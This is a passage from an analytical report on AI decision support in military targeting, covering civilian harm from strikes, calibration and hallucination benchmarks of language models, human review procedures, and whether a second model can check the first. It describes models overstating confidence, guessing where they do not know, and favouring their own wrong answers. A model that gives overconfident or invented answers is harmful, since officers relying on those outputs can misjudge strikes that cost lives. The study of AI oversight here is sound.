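Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Strikes rose by a factor of 2.4, and deaths per strike by a factor of 1.3. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but with so few cases, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

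The increase in strikes fits a program meant to find more targets faster, as Shabibi points out, but it also fits looser rules. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

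A before-and-after comparison in one country can't separate these causes. A comparison between Somalia and a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven was absent would help. A comparison between strikes that used Maven and similar strikes that didn't would be better, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which ones used AI. Deaths per strike did not fall in the study, which undercuts the claim that Maven made targeting visibly safer. They might still have risen even more without Maven.

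The Somali figures also contain no information about how operators used the software. The first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent, according to Katrina Manson's book. It is unclear whether accuracy was this low in Somalia, where the developers had plenty of drone footage to train on. Where it was, operators would have seen the software fail constantly, so complacency is a greater danger with later, more accurate systems.

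Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but someone still had to judge who was in it. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

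## Whether showing confidence helps

Software could show a confidence score for each statement, so that an officer can check the doubtful ones and spend less time on the rest. This works only if the score is roughly right and refers to the question the officer is deciding, and if the officer responds to it sensibly.

### What calibration means

A model is well calibrated if the statements it makes with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. A single case can't show whether a model is well calibrated. If a model is 70 percent sure that a warehouse holds rockets and the warehouse is empty, the estimate may still have been sound.

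In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested the calibration of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved mathematics. They had the model list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then attempt them all. They excluded 13 that already had a solution or were badly worded, which left 87.

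| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Settled | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 |

The usual summary figure, the expected calibration error, is the average gap, with each row counted in proportion to its size:

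(42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0) ÷ 87 = 51.3 points

A perfectly calibrated model would score zero. Settling nine open conjectures is impressive, but the stated probabilities implied about 54.

The model's stated probabilities were still useful for ranking. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher stated probability about 71 percent of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of about 0.71), compared with 50 percent by chance. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes, some of which used the same argument.

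Confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking cases usefully. A model that assigned 10 percent to all 87 conjectures would have been almost perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not have helped anyone choose which to attempt. Inflated scores that rank cases well are easier to correct if there are enough past results to work out that "80 percent" really means about 40 percent, though armies often lack those results.

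### Three ways to get a number from a language model

Researchers can sometimes measure how strongly a language model favors one response over others by reading the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). On a multiple-choice question, they compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. For a short answer, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "true". The method works less well for a paragraph, because a fact can be worded in many ways and each wording may have a low probability.

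In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this method on GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Those models are old, so the figures are only a rough guide to current ones. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that companies often restrict access to the token probabilities this method needs, and that training a model on human feedback can distort them.

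The simplest alternative is to ask the model how sure it is, though this measures the model's self-report, which may partly reflect how the request was phrased. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models for an answer and a probability on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some had unknowable answers, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A person who guesses among four options and says "25 percent" each time can expect a score of 0.1875.

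The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and gave nearly all its answers a confidence near 25 percent or above 80 percent. It came from the same company and model generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Since Maven's applications can run on different models, a confidence figure could be informative in one application and worthless in another.

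The mathematics test also asked models how confident they were, and its results were far worse. It used different models, but it also asked them to predict whether they could settle an open conjecture, which is harder than judging an answer they have just given. A good score on exam questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can judge its reading of an intercepted phone call.

The third method is to put the same question to the model several times and count how often the answers agree, which measures how stable the answer is. Invented details tend to change from one attempt to the next, so disagreement is a useful warning. But if a model always translates the Arabic word *jihaz* as "device", ten attempts will agree even when the caller meant a bride's belongings. ffrench-Constant and colleagues say that repeated sampling can improve estimates of uncertainty but takes more computation.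 They didn't test it, so its results can't be compared with those from asking the model how confident it is.

### How often current models guess

A model can also show low confidence by declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025), has 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics and penalizes wrong answers. The firm reasoned that scoring only right answers rewards a model for attempting every question. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly.

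Current models differ widely on this measure. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, that leaves 42, of which it guessed wrong on about 5 and declined 37. Someone who reads only its answers will find 93 percent of them right. A model that knew exactly as much but guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would give about 25 wrong answers, and only 70 percent of its answers would be right. (GPT-6.2 Astra actually knows more than Carbon, so its own figure should be better.)

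Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra guessed 51 percent of the time, down from 92 percent for its predecessor. The rate rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra.

These questions test a model's memory, whereas a model summarizing a report has the facts in its input. The guessing rate matters more when an officer asks something the file doesn't answer, such as the date of the newest image of a building. A model that guesses half the time might supply a plausible date, although a test of general knowledge doesn't give the exact rate for that task.

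### One number and three questions

Suppose a summary reads, "An informant reports that the warehouse holds rockets. Confidence: 95 percent." The number could mean confidence that the summary matches the informant's report, that the informant is right, or that the warehouse is a lawful target.

A summary can be much more likely to match its source than the source is to be true. If there is a 98 percent chance that the summary is faithful and a 60 percent chance that the informant's report is true, the chance that both hold is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 59 percent. At Minab, a summary that called the school a military facility would have deserved a high faithfulness score.

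A commander can't tell from either number whether a strike would be lawful. If the warehouse holds rockets but also has a clinic on the ground floor, the commander has to decide whether a strike would be proportionate. That judgment depends on values as well as facts, and there is no record of past outcomes to calibrate it against. Similarly, even if a report correctly identifies someone as a militia's bookkeeper, that person may still be a civilian under the law of war.

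### The American intelligence standard

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, has a full scale of probability words. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets it out in *Analytic Standards* (2015):

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
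| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, including its logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's grasp of the topic. Analysts usually express it as high, moderate or low. It would be low, for example, if the only source were an informant who last visited the warehouse eight months ago. An officer who knows this can look for a second source, but couldn't learn it from "70 percent" alone.

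National Intelligence University (2024) released a critique, written in 2019, arguing that the 2015 rule separating likelihood from confidence did not end the confusion among analysts and their readers. One reason is that the two rest on much of the same evidence. It makes little sense to call an invasion almost certain and then express low confidence in that judgment, because weak evidence can't support near certainty. The critique also found that analysts seemed to default to "moderate" confidence and that agencies defined the levels differently. In 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages for the judgment and letters for confidence in the sources, but dropped the experiment.

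*Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites research on why Canadian analysts were reluctant to express uncertainty in numbers. The analysts worried about false precision and about managers using the numbers to score their performance. For software, the second worry is a reason to use numbers, because evaluators can compute calibration error from numerical probabilities but not from a word like "moderate".

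The directive has no separate measure of how faithful a summary is to its sources. It assumes that the analyst who expresses the confidence has read them, which was reasonable in 2015. When a model writes the summary, the reader needs to know how likely the claim is, how good the evidence is, and whether the summary reports that evidence correctly.

### How a 95 percent accurate detector can usually be wrong

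Another common mistake is to read a detector's accuracy as the chance that a particular alert is right. Suppose software classifies buildings as military or civilian. Its sensitivity, the share of military buildings that it flags, is 95 percent. Its specificity, the share of civilian buildings that it correctly leaves unflagged, is also 95 percent. The staff run it on 10,000 buildings in a city where 1 percent are in military use:

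- Of the 100 military buildings, it flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 civilian buildings, it flags 5 percent, or 495.
- Of the 590 flagged buildings, 95 are military, which is 16 percent.

So about five in six flags are wrong. The result depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common military buildings are among those examined:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
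|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

If the developers tested the software on equal numbers of military and civilian buildings, they could truthfully report that 95 percent of its flags were right. But that figure would be badly wrong if it were shown to someone using the same software in the city.

A second detector with the same accuracy would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first detector's. If staff kept only the buildings that both detectors flagged, about 78 percent of them would be military. Running the same model twice on the same report adds almost nothing, because both runs tend to make the same errors. The Patriot batteries' matching reports of one false track likewise added almost no evidence.

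Israeli officers estimated Lavender's accuracy at about 90 percent by checking a sample of the names it marked, so their figure already reflects how rare militants were in the population and doesn't need this correction.

### Ninety percent confident, 25 percent right

An experimental US Air Force targeting program greatly overestimated its accuracy when its input data changed. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a talk about the program by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Staff then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said its accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", while its estimate of its own accuracy stayed at 90 percent.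 Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, dates the case to 2021.

Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That may be right, but it makes the problem worse for operators, because a program learns its confidence from the same examples as its answers. If the examples all show missiles from one angle, the program doesn't learn to lower its confidence at another. The confidence score was therefore least reliable at unfamiliar angles, where operators would have most needed a warning.

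The program recognized images, and Simpson gave round figures for a single test, so the case can't show how large the gap would be for a language model. But a similar failure is plausible if an army tests a model on formal Arabic and then uses it on phone calls in an unfamiliar dialect.

An average accuracy figure can also mislead. Livingstone reports Pentagon data in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but fewer than 30 percent in bad weather or other adverse conditions. An analyst who relied on the 60 percent figure in those conditions would overestimate Maven's accuracy by at least a factor of two.

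### What readers do with confidence

Even a well-calibrated model helps only if its confidence reaches the reader. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 Americans, who each saw 40 questions with a model's answers. In the first experiment, participants read the model's ordinary explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right, without seeing the model's token probabilities.

Participants did little better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information that the explanations didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

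Participants also trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (a median of 115 words) more than its short ones (a median of 34). But with the long explanations, they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when they saw only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is B." An intelligence summary that includes dates, sources and doubts will be longer, and readers might trust it more because of its length. However, most of the extra text in the experiment argued for the answer, and caveats may work differently.

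Hedged wording strongly affected participants' ratings, which were lowest for answers that began "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

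This is encouraging, but the researchers simulated the matched display from data they already had instead of testing it on a new group. Participants' own answers also did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model, and when they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model on the same questions. An officer who reads "I am not sure this means 'device'" and doesn't know Arabic has the same problem. The warning helps only if the officer can send the recording to a linguist or postpone the decision.

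People also respond to unfounded confidence. Participants trusted "I am sure" more even when the researchers had told the model to write it. West Point cadets likewise followed a supposedly well-tested source more often, although it was no more accurate. A badly calibrated confidence display could therefore do more harm than no display.

### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

There is little evidence that explanations help readers find the flaw in a wrong answer, though in theory they should. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether claims were true. Some had no help, while others had retrieved passages, a model's explanation, both, or a contrastive explanation, which argues for and against the claim. The explanations helped, except when they were convincingly wrong.

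When people who had help judged wrongly, their confidence still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanations produced lower confidence than retrieved passages did, so they don't always increase trust. But confidence was lower for right and wrong judgments alike, which did not show that readers had become better at spotting errors.

In one experiment described earlier, written explanations slightly raised the share of appropriate decisions but didn't make people more likely to override wrong advice. In another, extra information made Israeli personnel less averse to targeting software, but there was no evidence that they approved the right targets. There are few such studies, and they used very different tasks. So far they give an army more reason to expect explanations to change how often staff accept advice than to expect them to help staff reject wrong advice.

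### Which displays are worth using

The best-supported use of confidence is to decide what a person checks first. Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 statements, 50 of them false, and a confidence score flags 70 percent of the false statements and 30 percent of the true ones. These rates roughly match the ranking ability that Steyvers and colleagues measured for token probabilities. The score would flag 35 false statements and 285 true ones. An analyst who checks those 320 covers 70 percent of the errors by reviewing about a third of the statements.

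Only 11 percent of the flags mark a real error, so staff could get used to dismissing them, as doctors do with medication alerts. The 680 unflagged statements still contain 15 errors, which staff might miss because the software didn't flag them. Someone would have to check a random sample of the unflagged statements too.

A rule for what to do at each confidence level is probably better than a number that readers must interpret themselves. "Decision models" choose from fixed options and give a probability for each. Artificial Analysis scores them partly on the assumption that software will act on answers above some threshold and route the rest elsewhere. This approach would suit a narrow question such as "Does any report mention a clinic?" Staff would have to set the threshold by running tests on the army's own reports, and repeat the tests when the region, the language or the model changed.

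Hedging matched to the model's confidence has the best direct evidence of improving readers' judgment, though the studies used civilians, trivia and exam questions, and models that are now old. It would be a sensible default if someone has measured the confidence behind the words. There is no good case for showing an untested percentage that a model produces on request, or for using longer explanations to prevent over-reliance. The case for separate lines on likelihood and source quality rests more on experience and logic than on experiments, but they are still worth keeping because they show an officer what to check, which a combined score can't do.

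None of these displays would reveal a clinic that the summary left out, because a confidence score covers only the statements in the summary.

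## Review procedures that can catch an error

If a summary of reports on a warehouse leaves out a clinic that the reports mention, a reviewer has to open the reports to catch the omission, however carefully they reread the summary. A review is therefore worth having only if the reviewer has access to the evidence the summary left out and enough time to use it.

At Minab, reviewers may have lacked that evidence. Albergotti reports that they would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones. More reviewers with the same file would probably have reached the same conclusion.

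### Three reviewers and one summary

Suppose three reviewers check a batch of summaries, and each catches 70 percent of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent

But suppose all three read only the summaries, and 30 percent of the errors can't be detected from the summaries alone. Each reviewer can still catch 70 percent, but all three miss the same 30 percent, and so would a fourth. The table shows some cases in between, assuming that the reviewers' misses are independent for errors that can be detected from the summaries.

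| Errors that leave no trace in the summary | Each reviewer catches | Errors that get past all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 70% | 11% |
| 20% | 70% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 30% |

Each reviewer does equally well in every row, so an army that tested its reviewers one at a time would not notice the difference between the rows. In the last row, if one of the three reviewers read the source reports instead and caught 70 percent of errors of every kind, only 9 percent of errors would get through (0.3 × 0.3).

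### Eighty-six seconds per target

At 1,000 targets a day, one reviewer working around the clock would have 86 seconds per target. Keeping ten reviewers on duty at all times would allow about 14 minutes per target and take 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Three separate 14-minute reviews of every target would take 90 people. Fourteen minutes is enough to look at a recent image and read a few reports, but probably not to listen to several intercepted calls.

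Armies prepare many targets in advance. American officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. If ten reviewers had divided 1,000 targets among themselves and worked eight hours a day for the 30 days before the first strike, they could have spent 2.4 hours on each target. Just before the war, they could have spent another five minutes per target checking the newest image for changes, which would have taken the ten of them a little over eight hours.

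### Judging before seeing the model's answer

An analyst can look at the images and reports and write down what a building is before opening the model's summary. The analyst can then compare this answer with the model's. The army also gets a record of what its staff concluded without the model, which it needs in order to measure automation bias.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before seeing an AI's suggestion. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, depending on the design, answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

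| | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found it across all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. The overall score hardly changed, so participants must have made more mistakes when the AI was right, offsetting most of the gain. That trade may suit targeting if approving a wrong target is worse than missing a right one.

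The 27 percent figure is pooled from all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so the experiment doesn't show how much deciding before seeing the advice helps by itself. Later experiments don't settle this either. In one, West Point cadets answered before seeing advice and seldom changed their answers, but there was no comparison group that saw the advice first.

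Making a judgment before reading the summary also uses up some of the time the summary was meant to save. An army could limit the method to one question per target, such as "What is this building used for now?" A commander who receives only the summary can't use the method, because they have no evidence to judge independently.

### Source links and second translators

A link from each claim to its source makes checking faster. If a summary lists a story as confirmed by several sources, but the links all lead to one informant, the reader can see the mistake in seconds. Links take little effort to add once the software supports them, but people have to follow them and take in what they find, which many students in the prescribing experiment failed to do.

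Links don't reveal omissions, so software could also mark the passages in each report that the summary didn't use. The analyst could then skim those instead of rereading everything.

To check a translation against its source, a second linguist should listen to the recording before seeing the first translation. Someone who has just read "the device got to Abu Khalil's house" may not consider that *jihaz*, the word translated as "device", can also mean a bride's belongings. A second officer did catch the mistranslation of "payment" in Israel, but one anecdote can't show how many errors second translators catch. Linguists are scarce, so an army would probably have to reserve this check for the few calls on which the case against a target depends.

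### Random audits

Staff can audit a random sample of summaries by comparing each with the original reports or recordings, not just with a translation. If 2 percent of summaries contain a serious error, a sample of 50 has a 64 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance. At an hour each, 150 comparisons would take four people about a week.

An audit measures how often the process fails, but it doesn't protect a target that nobody sampled. It also achieves little if commanders accept a high error rate, as they reportedly did with Lavender. An army could guard against this by deciding beforehand the error rate at which it will stop using a tool.

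### Planted errors

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then shows screeners whether they noticed them. Real weapons are so rare that screeners could otherwise go months without seeing one. Inserting errors into summaries in the same way could counter complacency in analysts who have read hundreds of accurate ones, since they would keep encountering errors and learning which ones they had missed.

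Planted errors also show how well a review works, because the organizers know the right answers. If analysts catch 35 of 50, their estimated catch rate is 70 percent, with a plausible range of 56 to 81 percent. The estimate applies to real errors only if the planted ones are about as hard to spot.

The organizers should plant omissions as well as false statements. The evidence on how well people notice omissions is conflicting. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and models to detect in chains of reasoning. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of medical notes in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

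Planting errors to test reviewers is riskier in targeting than in airport screening. A planted weapon that confuses a screener leads to a suitcase search, but a planted report of a rocket store, if it stays in a target's file, may lead someone to bomb the building. Analysts should therefore see planted errors only in copies of the file that can't reach the strike list.

### An assigned critic

A unit can assign one person to argue that a proposed target is civilian, which gives that person a reason to search for evidence that nobody else wants to find. At Minab, a critic with internet access might well have found the school.

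Some indirect evidence supports requiring reviewers to rule out an alternative explicitly. Buçinca and colleagues count this as a forcing function, and they cite medical research in which such steps at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching people about bias beforehand. But a critic who sees only the summary will have to invent objections, and colleagues may learn to hear them without taking them seriously. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments after it failed to foresee the 1973 war, and the unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023.

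A serious critique could easily take an hour or more per target, so it makes the most sense for targets where many civilians could die if the file is wrong.

### Training

Training is the easiest procedure to add, but the evidence for it is weak. Explaining the two types of error to Skitka's students reduced only one of them, and the Pakistani physicians were still susceptible to flawed advice after a 20-hour course.

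CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends testing people who use decision-support systems in lethal operations, certifying their units periodically, and keeping records of mistakes. The records seem the most promising, because analysts could practice on cases their own colleagues misjudged. CSET's summary cites no tests of how much any of these steps would reduce errors.

### Can a second model check the first?

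A second language model can read every source report on every target, so the 86-second problem doesn't apply. But it may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a newer, better model to check another model's work therefore does not necessarily make the check more independent.

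Taking a vote among many models doesn't reliably catch errors. On the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the models was right 98.4 percent of the time, but a majority vote of 15 was right only 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Asking one model the same question repeatedly is also a poor test. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), GPT-4.1 answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80 percent of its answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but the finding is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof.

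A different model is usually a better checker than the one that wrote the text. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) and found that checking worked best when the checker and the writer came from different model families. The benefit was largest in mathematics and logic, so checking may help less with slang in an intercepted phone call.

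In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 software modules, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

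Some pairs of models also make the same errors far more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs on difficult science questions. Among trials in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2 percent for one pair to 47 percent for another. An army should measure this share on its own reports before choosing one model to check another.

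### Looking for what is missing

Models are much better at noticing a false statement than an omission. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of medical notes that differed by a single error and asked models to score each note against the consultation transcript. When the error was an added or altered fact, the models gave the flawed note the lower score 79 to 94 percent of the time. When it was an omission, they did so only 50 to 63 percent of the time, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

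Rewording the request didn't fix this, but splitting the task into steps helped. A model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. One version caught 25 percent of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the complete notes. Another caught 37 percent and wrongly flagged 6 percent. An army could use the same procedure on the warehouse reports, where the clinic would be one item on the list. But if the rates were similar, even the second version would miss about two in three of the reports that had omissions.

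### When the official record is wrong

The Minab file described a building that had changed its use. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested a similar problem with internet technical standards. Models had to decide whether an answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. They received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some trials they also received a line from an official-looking record that wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

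| Model | Caught from the documents alone | Caught when the wrong record was added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The record made every model perform worse, even though the models also had the evidence against it. In a person, this would look like strong automation bias. When Shah and colleagues warned the models that the record was incomplete, all except Gemma recovered most of their lost performance but also raised more false alarms.

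Satellite images are very different from technical standards, so these numbers don't transfer. But the result does suggest that, as an easy precaution, a model that rechecks a target should assess the recent images and reports before it receives the database's label, just as a human reviewer should judge before seeing the model's answer.

### What Palantir added to Maven

After the Minab strike, Palantir reportedly gave Maven a function to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". According to Erfan, who summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, the function is also meant to flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. It is unclear whether a language model does this work, and there are no public figures on how many bad targets the function catches.

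The new function's value depends on what data it can reach. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. If the function reads only a target's own file, it could find a contradiction within that file but not a note in another system. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. That would have given reviewers at Minab a source independent of the old label. Public maps can also be wrong, and an enemy could tamper with them, so a match should not count as clearance to strike.

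The function could also lead to new omission errors if staff assume it finds every outdated label. The Pentagon could measure this risk by running the function on copies of old files with known mistakes, including those for Minab and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### Optional vetting and the lost civilian-protection staff

Because American target vetting is reportedly optional, commanders can skip it when they are busiest. Warnings are also easy to ignore, and The New Arab reports that alerts were ignored before the Minab strike. A stronger procedure would keep a fixed site off the strike list until a named officer had checked it against a recent image. A commander could still make an exception, but would have to record it.

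The Pentagon's civilian-protection program, which began in 2022, provided a different kind of check. It called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and in-depth analysis of the risks to them, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Its specialists asked who was in and around a building, so they were more likely to look at evidence missing from the target's file than an intelligence analyst, who asks whether the building is military. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm, though they had no way to test this.

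Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the United States has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

### Field use and laboratory tests

Armies already use some of these procedures, but there appear to be no published field results on how many wrong targets any of them catches.

| Procedure | Tests | Use in the field |
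|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Laboratory-style online experiment with members of the public | No public record in targeting |
| Source links | Related experiment with medical students and a drug reference | Common in commercial AI tools |
| Second translator | No measured catch rate | Israel says an Arabic speaker reviews translations used to identify targets |
| Random audit | Sampling theory is well established | Israeli officers reportedly sampled Lavender's names |
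| Planted errors | Studies of medical notes and software | Airport screening |
| Assigned critic | Indirect evidence from medical diagnosis | Israeli military intelligence |
| Training | Experiments with students and physicians | Widespread |
| Second model | Question sets, medical notes and technical documents | Maven's new function may be an example |

The Swedish mammography trial provides much stronger evidence, but it tested a different arrangement. The radiologists always had the original image, so the trial supports using software to allocate human attention more than it supports having people review a summary.

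### What slower review costs

Reviewers also reject valid targets by mistake. If three reviewers can each veto a strike, and each independently rejects 5 percent of valid targets, together they will block strikes on about 14 percent of them. Some of those targets may be air defenses that will shoot at the army's pilots.

Delaying a strike can also kill civilians. Suppose staff spend 20 minutes checking each of 100 reported missile launchers. The check prevents three wrong strikes that would each have killed four civilians, but during the delay ten real launchers drive away and later fire. If each of them kills one civilian on average, the check saves 12 lives and the delay leads to 10 deaths. If each kills two, the delay leads to 20 deaths, and the army would have done better to strike sooner. There are no public figures for a real campaign, so checking could save or lose lives overall.

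Commanders also value speed because it can end an enemy's ability to fight back. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US Central Command had hit 5,500 targets in Iran by March 11, less than two weeks into the war.

These are good arguments for a short review of a launcher that may leave within the hour, but they are much weaker for a building that has been on a list for years. Erfan reports that Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. If an army used even half an hour of the saved time to check a recent image and the original reports, it would still work faster than before.

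## Meaningful human control

The procedures that give a reviewer independent evidence take time, and an army in a hurry can skip them. Campaigners and some governments want a rule against using force without meaningful human control. Under this standard, people must have enough information, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be truly theirs.

### Where the phrase comes from

The British advocacy group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 while campaigning for limits on autonomous weapons. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review new weapons for legality. It reasoned that hardly anyone would accept a machine that used force with no human control at all. It also reasoned that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals a target, without understanding the situation, does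 not control the weapon in any serious sense, and it included the word "meaningful" to exclude such cases.

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) distinguish meaningful from perfunctory control. They argue that the distinction applies just as well to decision-support systems, where a person always makes the final decision but may do little more than sign off.

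The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their actions if the process behind those actions is their own and responds to reasons. By "system" they mean the people and procedures as well as the machine. They set two conditions:

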